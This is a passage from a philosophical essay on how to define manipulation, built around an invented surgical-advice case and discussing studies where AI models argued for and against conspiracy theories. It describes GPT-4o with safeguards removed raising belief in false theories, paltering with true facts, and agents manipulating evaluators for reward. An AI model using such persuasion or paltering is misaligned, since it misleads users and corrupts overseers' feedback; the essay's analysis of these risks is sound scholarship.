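A leads Mara to the operation whether or not it is the better treatment, and B always leads her to the drug. With C or D, she chooses whichever treatment the evidence supports. Her credence after A does respond to the evidence, falling from 0.80 to 0.55, but not by enough to change her choice. An adviser who says A because it will get her into surgery either way is therefore manipulating her on Gorin's definition. An adviser who says it out of habit has the same effect on her, but the word "deliberately" excludes them.

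C is harder to judge. The partisan adviser might say C today because it will get Mara into surgery, but be ready to switch to A if the new study came out. The adviser's choice of C then doesn't track the reasons, even though C itself does. If "influence" means only the words' effect on Mara, this adviser isn't manipulating her today. If it includes the choice of words, the adviser is manipulating her, but then we can't tell whether an influence is manipulative without knowing what the speaker would have said in other circumstances. That brings the definition much closer to an aim-based one, and Mara can no longer apply it by examining her own reasoning.

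### Whether the influence would survive an explanation

Another test is whether the influence would still work if the speaker explained why they chose these words. Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that a chain of events is sufficient for manipulation if it has the desired effect "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Breakey says that rational manipulation fails a "sunlight test" because it can't work if the listener understands what is going on and has agreed to it. Some AI developers use a similar standard in their rules for models.

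The test gives sensible results in many cases. The railway clerk can explain that he said "in four minutes" because the train leaves in four minutes, and the passenger will still run. Jones can't tell religious voters that he quotes a book he doesn't believe in to make them think he is one of them. The man planning an enormous lie can't explain why he is being so helpful, so his help counts as manipulation under the test even though all his advice is good.

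If the partisan adviser uses A and then tells Mara, "I gave you the survival figure because the figure for deaths would have put you off", she will work out the other figure. Her credence will probably fall towards 0.65, where C would have left her, but she will still choose surgery. The effect on her choice therefore survives the explanation, but the effect on her belief doesn't. It seems right to look at the belief as well, because otherwise an adviser could make her as overconfident as they liked whenever she was going to choose surgery anyway.

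Some manipulation passes the test. The colleague who wants the alcoholic to relapse has already told her what he is doing, and Zaire could explain the adverts better than most of the people who placed them. Some innocent influence also fails it. A friend who talks about football to distract a grieving man from a funeral would spoil the effect by saying so. An adviser who gives Mara a full and fair briefing only because the hospital makes money from operations might lose her trust by admitting it, although her information would be no better afterwards. So a speaker who fails the test should at least have to justify the influence, but passing it doesn't show that the speaker is innocent.

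A predicting speaker can also choose the explanation for its effect. Suppose the partisan adviser could truthfully explain A in any of these ways:

- "It was the quickest way to tell you." Mara's credence would be 0.78.
- "People are often more frightened by the figure for deaths than they should be." Her credence would be 0.82.
- "The figure for deaths would have led you to choose the drug." Her credence would be 0.62.

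If the adviser gives the second explanation, A passes the test easily, because Mara becomes even more confident. She may also trust the adviser more for being open. Asking the adviser why they chose that explanation doesn't solve the problem, because they can choose their answer in the same way.

It would be better to give the speaker less choice about what to disclose. A hospital could require the adviser to show Mara every option they considered, the forecast for each and which treatment they wanted her to have. It could set the format before it knew which treatment any particular adviser would favour, so that the adviser couldn't choose the order or emphasis. Mara might find the document confusing, and reading it would change her credence too. But she would see that A leaves her credence at 0.80 and B at 0.45, although both report the same fact, which would give her a good reason to ask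 for the full briefing.

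## Leading people to true beliefs by non-rational means

The methods that philosophers call manipulative usually leave people with worse beliefs. A makes Mara more confident in the operation than the evidence warrants, and Jones's voters get a false idea of Jones. But a speaker who knows how each wording will affect a listener can also use these methods to correct the listener's false beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether that is still manipulation.

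### Three cases

Sam, a smoker, thinks smoking has a 10 per cent chance of killing him. The evidence supports 50 per cent, a figure he has read many times without taking it in. A health officer shows him a photograph of a diseased lung. He learns nothing new from it, but it frightens him, and his estimate rises to 50 per cent.

Priya is deciding whether to have a vaccine. In her town, 950 of 1,000 people are vaccinated. This winter, 19 of them went to hospital with the disease, as did 10 of the 50 unvaccinated people. The vaccine therefore cut the risk from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, even though 19 of the 29 hospital patients were vaccinated. Her doctor knows that if she hears about the 19, she will conclude that the vaccine is useless, so he tells her about the clinical trials and doesn't mention the hospital figures.

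The third case is a variation on Mara's. Her neighbour has just died during an operation very different from the one she is considering, and her fear lowers her credence by 0.20 whatever her adviser says. The full briefing now leaves her at 0.40 instead of 0.60, and A leaves her at 0.60 instead of 0.80. The evidence still supports 0.60, so the adviser says A.

All these numbers are invented. The table shows whether each case is manipulation on four of the definitions.

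| Definition | Sam's photograph | Priya's missing figure | Mara's survival figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim-based: the speaker tries to lead the listener astray | No | Probably not | No |
| Method-based: the influence is hidden | No | Yes | Yes |
| Method-based: the influence is non-rational | Yes, unless his fear counts as rational | No | Yes |
| Effect-based: the listener ends up with a less accurate belief | No | No | No |

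The method-based definitions disagree about Sam and Priya. Sam can see that the photograph is meant to scare him. Priya hears only sound arguments, but she doesn't know that her doctor has left something out. Her column has a "probably" because, by Noggle's norms, a person making a decision should attend to every relevant truth, and her doctor may think that the hospital figure is irrelevant, or only that she would misuse it.

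Effect-based definitions can also conflict. Christian Tarsney's definition compares Mara's choice with the one she would make if she had all the relevant information and enough time to think. With the full briefing, she would now choose the drug.

### Whether an accurate belief is enough

People who complain of manipulation often mean that someone led them into a mistake, and both Noggle and Mills include something like this in their definitions. Sam can't make that complaint, because he used to underestimate a serious danger and no longer does.

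One objection is that manipulation still seems wrong when the result is good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He may well be right to do so, but it would still have been better to find another way. The encyclopedia also points out that people often experience manipulation as a violation, and the badness of making a mistake may not explain why.

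A defender of the accuracy view can answer that Irving's tactic probably does involve a mistake. He might make Tonya feel guiltier than she should, even though her decision is a good one. That answer works, but it also counts against Mara's adviser. Mara's credence of 0.60 is accurate only because two errors cancel out. She is too afraid of surgery because of her neighbour, and too reassured by the word "alive". If the fear fades before the reassurance does, her credence will rise to 0.80. Sam's new estimate doesn't depend on a second error.

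### Nudges to reason

Another defence is that some of these influences don't bypass reason. Levy (2017), in *Nudges in a post-truth world*, defines a "nudge to reason" as a nudge that changes people's minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence. His main example is choosing who delivers a correction. In one study he describes, conservatives accepted corrections of myths about Barack Obama's policies from a conservative think tank and news channel, but the same kind of correction from a liberal think tank and channel made them think worse of Obama. In another study, Republicans who corrected myths about Obama's health reform persuaded liberals as well as conservatives.

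Levy argues that choosing the messenger doesn't bypass people's reasoning, even though the facts are the same whoever reports them, because judging the messenger is part of reasoning. If someone says something that hurts her own side, she has probably seen strong evidence for it. He counts a mental process as part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation, even if the person doesn't notice it or wouldn't recognise it as reasoning. Emotions can qualify, since they direct attention to some options over others, and people with certain emotional deficits make bad decisions. In a later paper, *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, he goes further and argues that well-designed nudges give people reasons.

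Geoff Keeling objected that nudges to reason can still threaten autonomy, for example if a government makes newspapers print articles from a different political perspective. Levy answers in *Nudges to reason* (2017) that if the government does this secretly, the problem is the deception, and people can also deceive each other with arguments. This is a fair defence of nudges in general, but it means that a nudge can appeal to someone's reason and still be manipulative.

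Levy wouldn't defend a nudge as an appeal to reason if it uses a mental mechanism that doesn't reliably track the truth, even if it happens to make someone's belief more accurate. Some mechanisms may have evolved to raise many false alarms, because missing a real danger was so much worse. Sam's reaction to the photograph could come from a mechanism of this kind. A photograph of a surgical wound might frighten him just as much, and put him off an operation that would save his life. The reassurance Mara gets from A doesn't look much more reliable, since B reports the same fact and frightens her.

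A speaker who can predict people can also make good messengers less trustworthy. A Republican's praise for Obama's reform is strong evidence if hardly any Republican would give it insincerely. But if one Republican in 1,000 would endorse a given false claim, a campaign that approached 5,000 of them would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. Listeners who didn't know about the search would give that person's word too much weight, although their habit of trusting people who speak against their own side is usually sensible.

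### Doing the right thing for the wrong reason

Massimo Renzo, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, thinks that a manipulator interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons for action. The manipulator may intend her to do something she has no good reason to do, or to do the right thing for the wrong reason. On Renzo's view, the manipulator uses her ability to reason and choose for his own ends, rather than disabling it. This is true even of a manipulator who wants only to help her reach her own goals, because he is still deciding for her whether and how she will pursue them.

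Renzo's view explains what may be wrong in Mara's case. She chooses the treatment that the evidence supports, but partly because of a reassuring word. Sam acts for the right reason if the photograph makes him grasp the risk and he gives up smoking because of the risk, but not if he gives up only because he can't bear to look at the packets, even though his estimate of the risk is now accurate.

The best reply is that Mara wasn't responding well to her reasons before the adviser spoke. Her neighbour's death would have led her to choose the drug, though it gave her no reason to. The adviser is trying to make up for this failure, whereas Renzo's manipulator intends to cause one.

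The strength of this reply depends on what else the adviser could have said. The adviser could tell Mara that her neighbour had a different and much riskier operation, then give her the full briefing. If that would bring her to 0.60, the adviser has no excuse for using A, because Mara could have reached the same credence for good reasons. Renzo's objection is weaker if the adviser foresees that no explanation will reduce her fear. Even then, the adviser could tell Mara that fear seems to be affecting her judgement and ask how she would like to deal with it.

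### Leaving out a misleading truth

Priya's doctor is doing what Breakey calls rational manipulation, because he withholds a fact that he expects would mislead her. Breakey gives three reasons for thinking this wrongs her. She hasn't agreed to let him filter the evidence. He fails to respect her as someone who can reason, because he assumes she can't handle all the evidence. And she has the right to form her own beliefs and make her own choices, even if he reasons better than she does.

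The third reason would apply even if the doctor were never wrong. Doctors do make mistakes, and Breakey adds that people tend to overrate their own judgement. Priya also loses the chance to learn why the hospital figure is misleading, so she could make the same mistake about the next vaccine.

Stephen John takes the opposite view about science communication. He argues that experts' duties to the public should ultimately depend on what will help people know more. He says non-experts have a false picture of how science works, so they may wrongly doubt good findings when they see scientists' ordinary practices, as some did in the "climategate" controversy about climate research. John concludes that experts sometimes have reason to hide how they work.

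Breakey replies that this treats people's beliefs as instruments. He also worries that officials who start by suppressing misleading truths might go on to suppress politically inconvenient ones. He allows that suppression might be justified in rare, urgent, high-stakes cases, but not in everyday life.

It would be easier for the doctor to explain that most of the hospital patients were vaccinated only because nearly everyone in town has been, and that the risk was 2 per cent with the vaccine and 20 per cent without it. John's argument is stronger when an explanation would take hours or when the speaker foresees that it will fail.

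On Breakey's view, whether the doctor is manipulating Priya also depends on his purpose. In Breakey's example about abortion, Anna would not be manipulating Bob if she left out the same facts just to avoid wasting time on a red herring. Priya's doctor is probably just saving time if he would still leave out the hospital figure were she certain to conclude that the vaccine works. The definition therefore depends on an aim again, but here the aim is to give someone a true belief, which Noggle's 1996 definition treats as innocent.

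### Whether the technique would also spread a falsehood

Another way to judge these cases is to ask whether the same technique would have produced the belief if the belief had been false. If a technique convinces 80 per cent of listeners whether or not the claim is true, a listener learns nothing about the claim's truth from being convinced. If the technique convinces 80 per cent when the claim is true and only 20 per cent when the claim is false, a listener who was 50 per cent sure beforehand can reasonably be 80 per cent sure once convinced.

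A frightening photograph seems to do badly on this test, since someone could also make one about a harmless vaccine. A also does badly, because it would have led the original Mara to choose the operation even after a new study favoured the drug. Leaving out awkward figures would also help a doctor promote a useless vaccine, although he would have no good trials to cite.

Gorin's definition applies a similar test to the speaker, and an honest health officer would pass it. A tobacco company's rival might fail it, but both would show Sam the same picture. Sam usually can't find out what a speaker would have done if the facts were different, so to protect himself, he needs to know how well the technique persuades people of false claims.

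### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Experiments on conspiracy theories have tested one technique for both true and false conclusions. In the first study, which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024, each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI model summarized the belief in a statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The AI then argued against the belief in conversation, and the participant rated the statement again. The effects were large, at 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, and had barely faded two months later.

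The researchers had told participants they would be talking to a neutral AI system. On the hidden-influence definition, this looks like manipulation that led people to more accurate beliefs. The effect might also have come from something other than evidence, such as deference to a machine or the warmth of the conversation.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested these explanations by changing one feature at a time. Their first experiment had 1,290 American participants, divided at random among eight versions. These are the results for six of them:

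| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told the AI to inform instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Without evidence, the AI still said the theory was false, but used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy. It averaged 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

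In a second experiment, with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after the usual conversation and by 11.8 after a single message written for the participant. It fell by 1.4 after a conversation about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

The influence largely passes Breakey's sunlight test, because it still works when people know what the AI is trying to do. But the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so openness may weaken the effect a little. The instruction to avoid evidence removed several things at once, including sources and precise claims, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

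Earlier follow-ups in 2025 supported the same conclusion. Costello and colleagues report that Boissin and colleagues found a similar effect when participants believed they were talking to a human expert. Lin and colleagues found that AI canvassers in the Canadian and Polish elections were much less persuasive without factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that supplying lots of facts and evidence was the most effective strategy on British political issues.

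The method can also work when few facts are available. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 participants) and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 participants). In both experiments, belief fell about 7 points further after the AI argued against the theory than after an unrelated conversation. It also fell about 6 points further than it did among people who read a list of the known facts. In the Trump conversations, the AI relied less on rational argument than it did with older theories and put more emphasis on the need for caution when little is known.

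Caution is a good response to thin evidence whether or not there was a conspiracy. But the AI recommended it to people who suspected one and not to people who were just as sure, on equally thin evidence, that the gunman had acted alone.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested directly whether the technique also works for falsehoods. They asked people about conspiracy theories they were unsure of, then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against each person's theory. A separate AI fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false and 2 per cent true. The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o:

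| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the AI moved people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from it, but large shifts were more common when it argued against the theory. In that case 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for the theory. Participants in the first experiment couldn't easily tell which kind of AI they had. They gave both similar ratings for bias, and they rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as somewhat stronger. After a second conversation rebutted the AI's false claims, they believed the theory less than they had at the start.

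Telling the AI to be accurate made a large difference, partly because it failed to argue for the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to. When it did argue for the theory, it still raised belief 64 per cent as much as the standard version did. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, or using true statements to mislead. The AI could stress suggestive facts and leave out their context, much as the partisan adviser could with Mara. Limiting a speaker to accurate claims therefore favours true conclusions, but not decisively.

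Whether the original conversations pass the test depends on how we describe the technique. "A conversation full of apparent facts" works about as well for falsehoods as for truths, while "a conversation full of accurate facts" works considerably better for truths. The narrower description seems fairer to the 2024 study, because evidence appears to have produced most of the change in belief and the beliefs being corrected were nearly all false. But a listener who can't check the facts during the conversation doesn't know which technique the AI is using on her.

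Which side the AI argues is a separate question. In these experiments it was told to argue against every theory it was given, presumably including a few true ones. In a fourth experiment, with 1,272 people and four newer models, three models raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to argue for a theory. The other, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory anyway, and belief fell by 14 points. GPT-5.2 would do still better on the test if it also refused to argue against true theories, but the experiment included too few true theories to show whether it does.

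## Definitions by the effect on the listener

Effect-based definitions identify manipulation by how it changes the listener, and most leave out the speaker's mind. Similarly, Costello and colleagues could measure how far GPT-4o moved people towards a conspiracy theory without deciding whether it wanted to convince them.

### Why leave out the speaker's mind

One reason to define manipulation by its effect is that people disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, adds that even if everyone agreed that a model had intentions, it would be hard to say which ones, because humans have thousands of years of experience in reading each other but hardly any in reading machines. The intentions of the people using a model can't always stand in for the model's either. If a political campaign has a model write a separate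 text message to each voter, some messages may be misleading without anyone on the staff knowing or wanting it.

The other reason is that the harm can be the same whatever the speaker intends. A model that persuades people to buy a harmful product is dangerous, Tarsney writes, "regardless of what's going on inside its head". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions several studies of products, including some AI companions, that developers optimised to keep people using them. These products can make users psychologically dependent or reinforce harmful beliefs, though their developers may have wanted only engagement.

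Some accounts include the speaker's goals. Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, holds that a deceiver must at least be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Tarsney agrees that a system's mental states might help predict its behavior, since a system that intends to deceive may do so in more situations. But this makes intentions useful evidence of danger rather than part of the definition of manipulation.

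### Faulty beliefs, with or without a manipulator

Anne Barnhill's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, resembles Noggle's from 1996 but describes a result instead of an attempt. Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone so that their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for such states, in a way that is typically not in their interest, or probably not in this situation.

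A probably counts as manipulation, because it makes Mara more confident than the evidence warrants, and overconfidence is typically bad for patients. But if a friend overpraises a nervous lecturer just before she goes on stage, her false confidence will probably help her, so by this definition the friend may not be manipulating her. Jongepier and Klenk doubt that manipulation has to go against the listener's interest, because some helpful nudges seem manipulative, as does some flattery at the start of a romance.

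Allen Wood goes further and allows that something can subvert people's decision-making without a manipulator. He connects manipulation with the Marxist idea of ideology, in which widespread false beliefs can help one class exploit another. For example, every leaflet and website from Mara's hospital might quote survival figures because each writer copied the last. Patients would be systematically overconfident even though nobody had tried to make them so. Benn and Lazar, in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, similarly argue that the manipulation objection to AI systems that target people is more convincing when it concerns the structure of society than when it concerns individual interactions.

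### A definition for language agents

In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) wanted a definition that developers could apply to AI systems that act only by writing text. They started from a biological account of animal deception, which can be applied without knowing what the deceiver intends. In this sense, a harmless fly with a wasp's stripes deceives a bird if the bird leaves it alone. The bird's response benefits the fly and would be appropriate if the fly could sting, but it can't.

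Their definition of manipulation has a similar structure. A language agent's communication is manipulative if a person registers something from the agent and responds in a way that benefits the agent, as a result of at least one of these causes:

- The communication bypassed her rational deliberation.
- She adopted a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or a misplaced emotion.
- She was under pressure, because the agent would impose a cost on her for not doing what it said.

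"Benefit" can mean a higher score on the developers' training objective, or on one they infer from the agent's behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Kenton and colleagues include benefit in their definition to separate manipulation from error. Developers can't eliminate every error because errors have too many causes, but they choose the training objective, so they may be able to stop a system from benefiting when it misleads people.

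Suppose a hospital trains an AI adviser by rewarding it for every operation. Under this definition, the adviser manipulates Mara if it says A and she chooses surgery because she is overconfident, but not if she chooses it after a full and fair briefing. If the hospital rewards only correct figures, saying A isn't manipulation either, because the adviser gains nothing from her choice. The definition can therefore distinguish advisers like the partisan one from advisers like the hurried one without examining anyone's intentions.

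This definition depends partly on how the response came about, so it isn't purely effect-based. It is also very broad, as Kenton and colleagues admit. A story with a surprising twist could count, because it leads readers to believe something false for a while. They accept this because they would rather flag harmless cases than miss dangerous ones. Tarsney objects to the benefit condition. He thinks the training objective is too narrow a measure of what benefits an AI, and that inferring its objectives from its behaviour involves most of the difficulty of reading its mind.

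### Moving away from what the listener would endorse

Tarsney wants to hold AI systems to a stricter standard than people apply to each other. People put up with advertisers who mention only a product's strengths, partly because everyone expects it and partly because humans are similar enough in ability that nobody can gain too much this way. A model might do far more damage with the same methods. He sets three requirements for his definitions:

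- They must cover more than false statements. A politician can mislead people by saying that some of them may have to pay higher taxes when all of them will.
- They must not depend on attributing mental states to an AI, or on finding a human whose mental states could stand in for them.
- They must judge an effect by what the listener herself would endorse, not by what is true, rational or good for her.

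To meet the last requirement, Tarsney imagines the listener in "semi-ideal conditions", where she has been shown all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think for a question of that difficulty. He doesn't assume that she draws the right conclusions or even that she reasons well. He wants researchers to be able to put real people in roughly these conditions and see what they think.

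A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs about it further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. It is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions.

For a yes-or-no question, let p be the listener's credence before the statement, p′ her credence afterwards, and q the credence she would endorse. The statement is deceptive if it tends to make |p′ − q| greater than |p − q|. For a choice, let O be the option she would choose if the speaker did nothing, and O′ the option she chooses after the statement. The statement is manipulative if it tends to make her choose an O′ that she would regard, under semi-ideal conditions, as worse than O.

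The informed Mara "endorses" a belief or choice if she would approve of it for the actual Mara, in the actual Mara's circumstances. The two may have reason to do different things. For example, the informed Mara doesn't need to ask the adviser more questions, but she might well want the actual Mara to ask some before deciding.

Suppose that the full briefing puts Mara in semi-ideal conditions and that she would endorse the credence and the choice it leads to. Then q is 0.60. Silence leaves her credence 0.30 away from q, A leaves it 0.20 away and B 0.15, so neither A nor B is deceptive. Neither is manipulative either, because A changes her choice from the drug to the operation, which she would endorse, and B leaves her with the drug she would have taken anyway. Even the partisan adviser isn't manipulating her. This result is hard to accept, though it depends on comparing A and B with silence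 and on how well semi-ideal conditions work as a point of comparison.

### The argument against an objective standard

A seemingly simpler definition calls a statement deceptive if it leads people away from the truth or the evidence, and manipulative if it leads them to do something harmful. Tarsney argues that this would allow, and perhaps require, AI systems to be paternalistic. A system could conceal evidence about vaccine side effects so that people reached the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe, or exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise to get people to do more of it. Most people would call this deceptive or manipulative, even if it was for the listener's own good.

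Anyone who wanted to allow only the benign cases would have to decide which beliefs are justified and what is good for people. Tarsney thinks these judgements would be controversial in exactly the cases where paternalism seemed necessary. In practice, developers or regulators would be training AI systems to spread their own beliefs and values.

In the version of Mara's case where her neighbour has died, an adviser required to match the evidence would prefer A, which leaves her at 0.60, to the full briefing, which leaves her at 0.40. By Tarsney's definition, A is manipulative if she would stand by her choice of the drug after hearing everything and thinking it over.

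This is a good argument against letting developers choose people's conclusions for them, but a weaker one against paternalistic methods. Suppose Priya's doctor gets her to have the vaccine by leaving out the hospital figures. On Tarsney's definition, he has manipulated her if she would reject the vaccine after studying all the evidence, but not if she would endorse her choice. He has filtered the evidence in the same way either way, so Breakey's complaint that he doesn't trust her to handle it applies in both cases.

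### Better beliefs and a worse choice

An effect-based definition also has to specify which effect matters, because the same information can improve a person's beliefs and worsen her choice. One of Armstrong's readers gave an example with two gambles, Red and Blue, in which this happens even though the listener reasons perfectly. She expects Red to pay 1 on average and Blue to pay 2, but they really pay 1/2 and 2/3. The speaker shows her accurate results from Blue alone, so she correctly lowers her estimate of Blue and switches to Red, which pays less.

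In the reader's version, her uncertainty about each average follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If individual results vary by the same amount, her initial estimate carries as much weight as one result. After n results with an average of 2/3, her estimate for Blue is (2 + 2n/3)/(n + 1). Three results lower it to 1, equal to Red, and a fourth lowers it to about 0.93, so she switches to Red.

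| | Red | Blue | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average | 0.50 | 0.67 | |
| Her estimate at the start | 1.00 | 2.00 | Blue |
| After four results from Blue | 1.00 | 0.93 | Red |
| After very many results from Blue | 1.00 | 0.67 | Red |
| After three more results, from Red, averaging 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.67 | Blue |

After very many results from Blue, her error about Blue has shrunk from 4/3 to almost zero and her error about Red is still 1/2, so her beliefs are much more accurate overall. Yet she now wins an average of 1/6 less per play than she would have by staying with Blue.

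Under a definition that added up the accuracy of all the listener's beliefs, what the speaker did would be acceptable. Tarsney's definition applies to one question or choice at a time. By that definition, the results are deceptive about whether Blue pays more than Red, since her credence that it does falls from about 0.76 to 0.37, though they aren't deceptive about how much Blue pays. They are also manipulative with respect to her choice of gamble. Almost any statement could be misleading about something, so it makes sense to concentrate on the questions that the listener's choices depend on.

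Looking only at her immediate choice would also be a mistake, because A and the full briefing both lead the original Mara to choose surgery, but only A leaves her overconfident.

People can correct some of these mistakes through experience. A gambler who switches to Red will soon learn what Red pays, and will go back to Blue after a few disappointing results. Mara can't learn this way, because she can't have the operation several times to see how it usually turns out.

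### The streak of mud

One objection to effect-based definitions is that they include accidents. A man thinks it is unlucky to step on a crack. He mistakes a streak of mud on the pavement for a crack, steps into the road to avoid it and gets hit by a bicycle. He has a false belief and an irrational fear, he has acted against his own interest, and he would have walked straight on if he had looked more closely, but nothing has manipulated him. Jongepier and Klenk make the general point that people can end up in a harmful state in many ways, not all of which involve manipulation.

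The simplest reply is to limit the definition to communication, as Tarsney does with "statements" and Kenton and colleagues do with "language agents". That excludes the mud, but not statements that mislead by accident. Suppose Mara is about to choose the operation when she picks up a leaflet in which a printing fault has turned "90 of 100 patients are alive" into "30 of 100". She takes the drug instead. On Tarsney's definition, the leaflet is manipulative.

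The benefit condition would usually, but not always, exclude such a case. If an AI adviser earned a commission on the drug and got the figure wrong by chance, Mara would have adopted a faulty belief and her response would benefit the adviser. Kenton and colleagues want to capture manipulation that the training objective encourages, but their wording also covers a chance mistake that happens to benefit the speaker. To exclude that mistake as well as the mud and the leaflet, a definition would have to require that the tendency to mislead helps explain why the influence occurred.

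*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* excludes the mud case differently, by arguing that an injustice explains manipulated behaviour. The injustice needn't involve anyone's intentions, so technology can manipulate people, but a streak of mud is normally bad luck rather than an injustice. However, this definition requires a theory of which influences are unjust, and people may disagree about that as much as they do about manipulation.

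Tarsney could accept that his definitions include accidents, because he is proposing a standard for AI systems rather than analysing the ordinary word. He is willing to count behaviour that nobody would call deceptive in a human. A regulator might reasonably want to know how often a product misleads people before asking why it does so.

The cause still matters when someone has to fix the problem. Tarsney expects models to invent fewer facts as they become more capable, but deception and manipulation to become more serious, other things being equal. His definitions put an invented fact and a calculated half-truth in the same category if they mislead people equally, but ordinary speakers seem to distinguish them. Baron, as Jongepier and Klenk explain, points out that it would be strange to apologise for manipulating a friend and add that you hadn't realised you were doing it. An apology for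 accidentally misleading a friend would sound normal.

### Rewarding a speaker for good effects

Armstrong worries that rewarding an AI for producing understanding gives it mental states in the listener to aim for. The same worry applies to rewards based on these definitions. It is especially serious when the speaker can predict the listener, because the speaker can then search all the available wordings for one that produces the rewarded state.

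Tarsney suggests something close to Armstrong's idea. In principle, evaluators could compare people's beliefs and choices before using a model, after using it, and under semi-ideal conditions. Developers could then train the model to mislead people less. He thinks this would take thousands of hours of human work for each model, so he proposes "defensive systems", AI systems that detect misleading statements by other AIs and add useful context. Developers could train a defensive system by rewarding it when its statements lead people to the conclusions that others reached after long inquiry.

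A defender can reply that the system's target depends on what listeners would endorse, not on an aim of the speaker's own. If new evidence changed what they would endorse, the target would change too, whereas the partisan adviser would keep trying to get Mara into surgery. This answers the worry about the aim but not the one about the method. Suppose an adviser earns 10 points if Mara makes the choice she would endorse, and loses points for time as before. If she would endorse the operation, A scores 9 and the full briefing scores 4, as they did for the partisan adviser, so the two advisers will say the same thing.

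Tarsney would probably not be troubled by this, since he thinks an AI may use intuitions or mental shortcuts if they lead people to beliefs and choices they would endorse on informed reflection. Rewarding accurate credences as well as choices would at least favour the briefing over A. But a predicting speaker might also bring Mara's credence to exactly 0.60 with a warm smile and a hint about what other patients choose.

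One of Armstrong's readers proposed avoiding target states. The speaker would instead share whichever facts were most valuable to the listener, judged by the listener's own beliefs and preferences. Another reader replied that information can never have a negative value on this measure, although it can do harm. In the gambles, the listener would at first value learning exactly what Blue pays at about 0.08 per play, since she might discover that Blue is worse than Red, but learning it actually leaves her 1/6 per play worse off. She would also value learning exactly what Red pays at about 0.08, so the measure gives the speaker no reason to prefer that fact, which is harmless. Learning both, which she would value at about 0.20, would lead her to the right gamble. The proposal therefore works well if the speaker can tell her everything relevant, but it can fail if the speaker has to leave something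 out.

Rewarding the adviser for how well informed Mara feels would be worse. Kenton and colleagues warn that an agent may manipulate people into giving it better feedback, and suggest that a separate person could evaluate it instead. That evaluator could ask Mara questions the adviser hadn't seen, such as how long the recovery takes or what new evidence should make her prefer the drug. A smile and a hint might produce a credence of 0.60, but they wouldn't help her answer those questions. The adviser would still be trying to produce a state of Mara's mind, but she could hardly reach that state without learning the facts.

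## The baseline against which an effect is measured

Wording B, which gives the figure for deaths, leaves Mara with a credence of 0.45 that the operation is better for her. Whether B pushed her towards the operation or away from it depends on the baseline, the situation we compare her actual belief with. If the adviser had said nothing, her credence would have been 0.30, so B raised it by 0.15. Compared with her average credence across the four wordings, 0.625, B lowered it by 0.175. If the full briefing, D, puts her in Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions, the baseline is 0.60 and B lowered her credence by 0.15.

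| Wording | Mara's credence | Compared with silence (0.30) | Compared with the average wording (0.625) | Compared with semi-ideal conditions (0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (survival figure) | 0.80 | +0.50 | +0.175 | +0.20 |
| B (figure for deaths) | 0.45 | +0.15 | −0.175 | −0.15 |
| C (both figures, survival first) | 0.65 | +0.35 | +0.025 | +0.05 |
| D (full briefing) | 0.60 | +0.30 | −0.025 | 0 |

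The difference between two wordings is the same in every column, so A always leaves Mara 0.35 higher than B. But a rule such as "influence the listener as little as possible" requires different things depending on the baseline. If the baseline is silence, an adviser who has to say something should say B, and Mara will take the drug. If it is the average wording, C and D are equally good. If it is semi-ideal conditions, the adviser should give her the briefing.

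Tarsney's definition uses two of these baselines, with silence as the starting point and semi-ideal conditions as the target. Under this definition, A and B are neither deceptive nor manipulative, but only because silence leaves Mara so far from the target. The average wording leaves her only 0.025 away. If the average wording were the starting point, A, B and even C would be deceptive. B would also be manipulative, since Mara would choose the operation at 0.625 but takes the drug after hearing B.

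### Her earlier belief and the silent adviser

The simplest baseline is what the listener thought before hearing the speaker. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that measuring harm against this baseline means assuming that any significant change in a person is harmful. People change without anyone manipulating them, and many changes are good, as when a news service keeps its readers informed.

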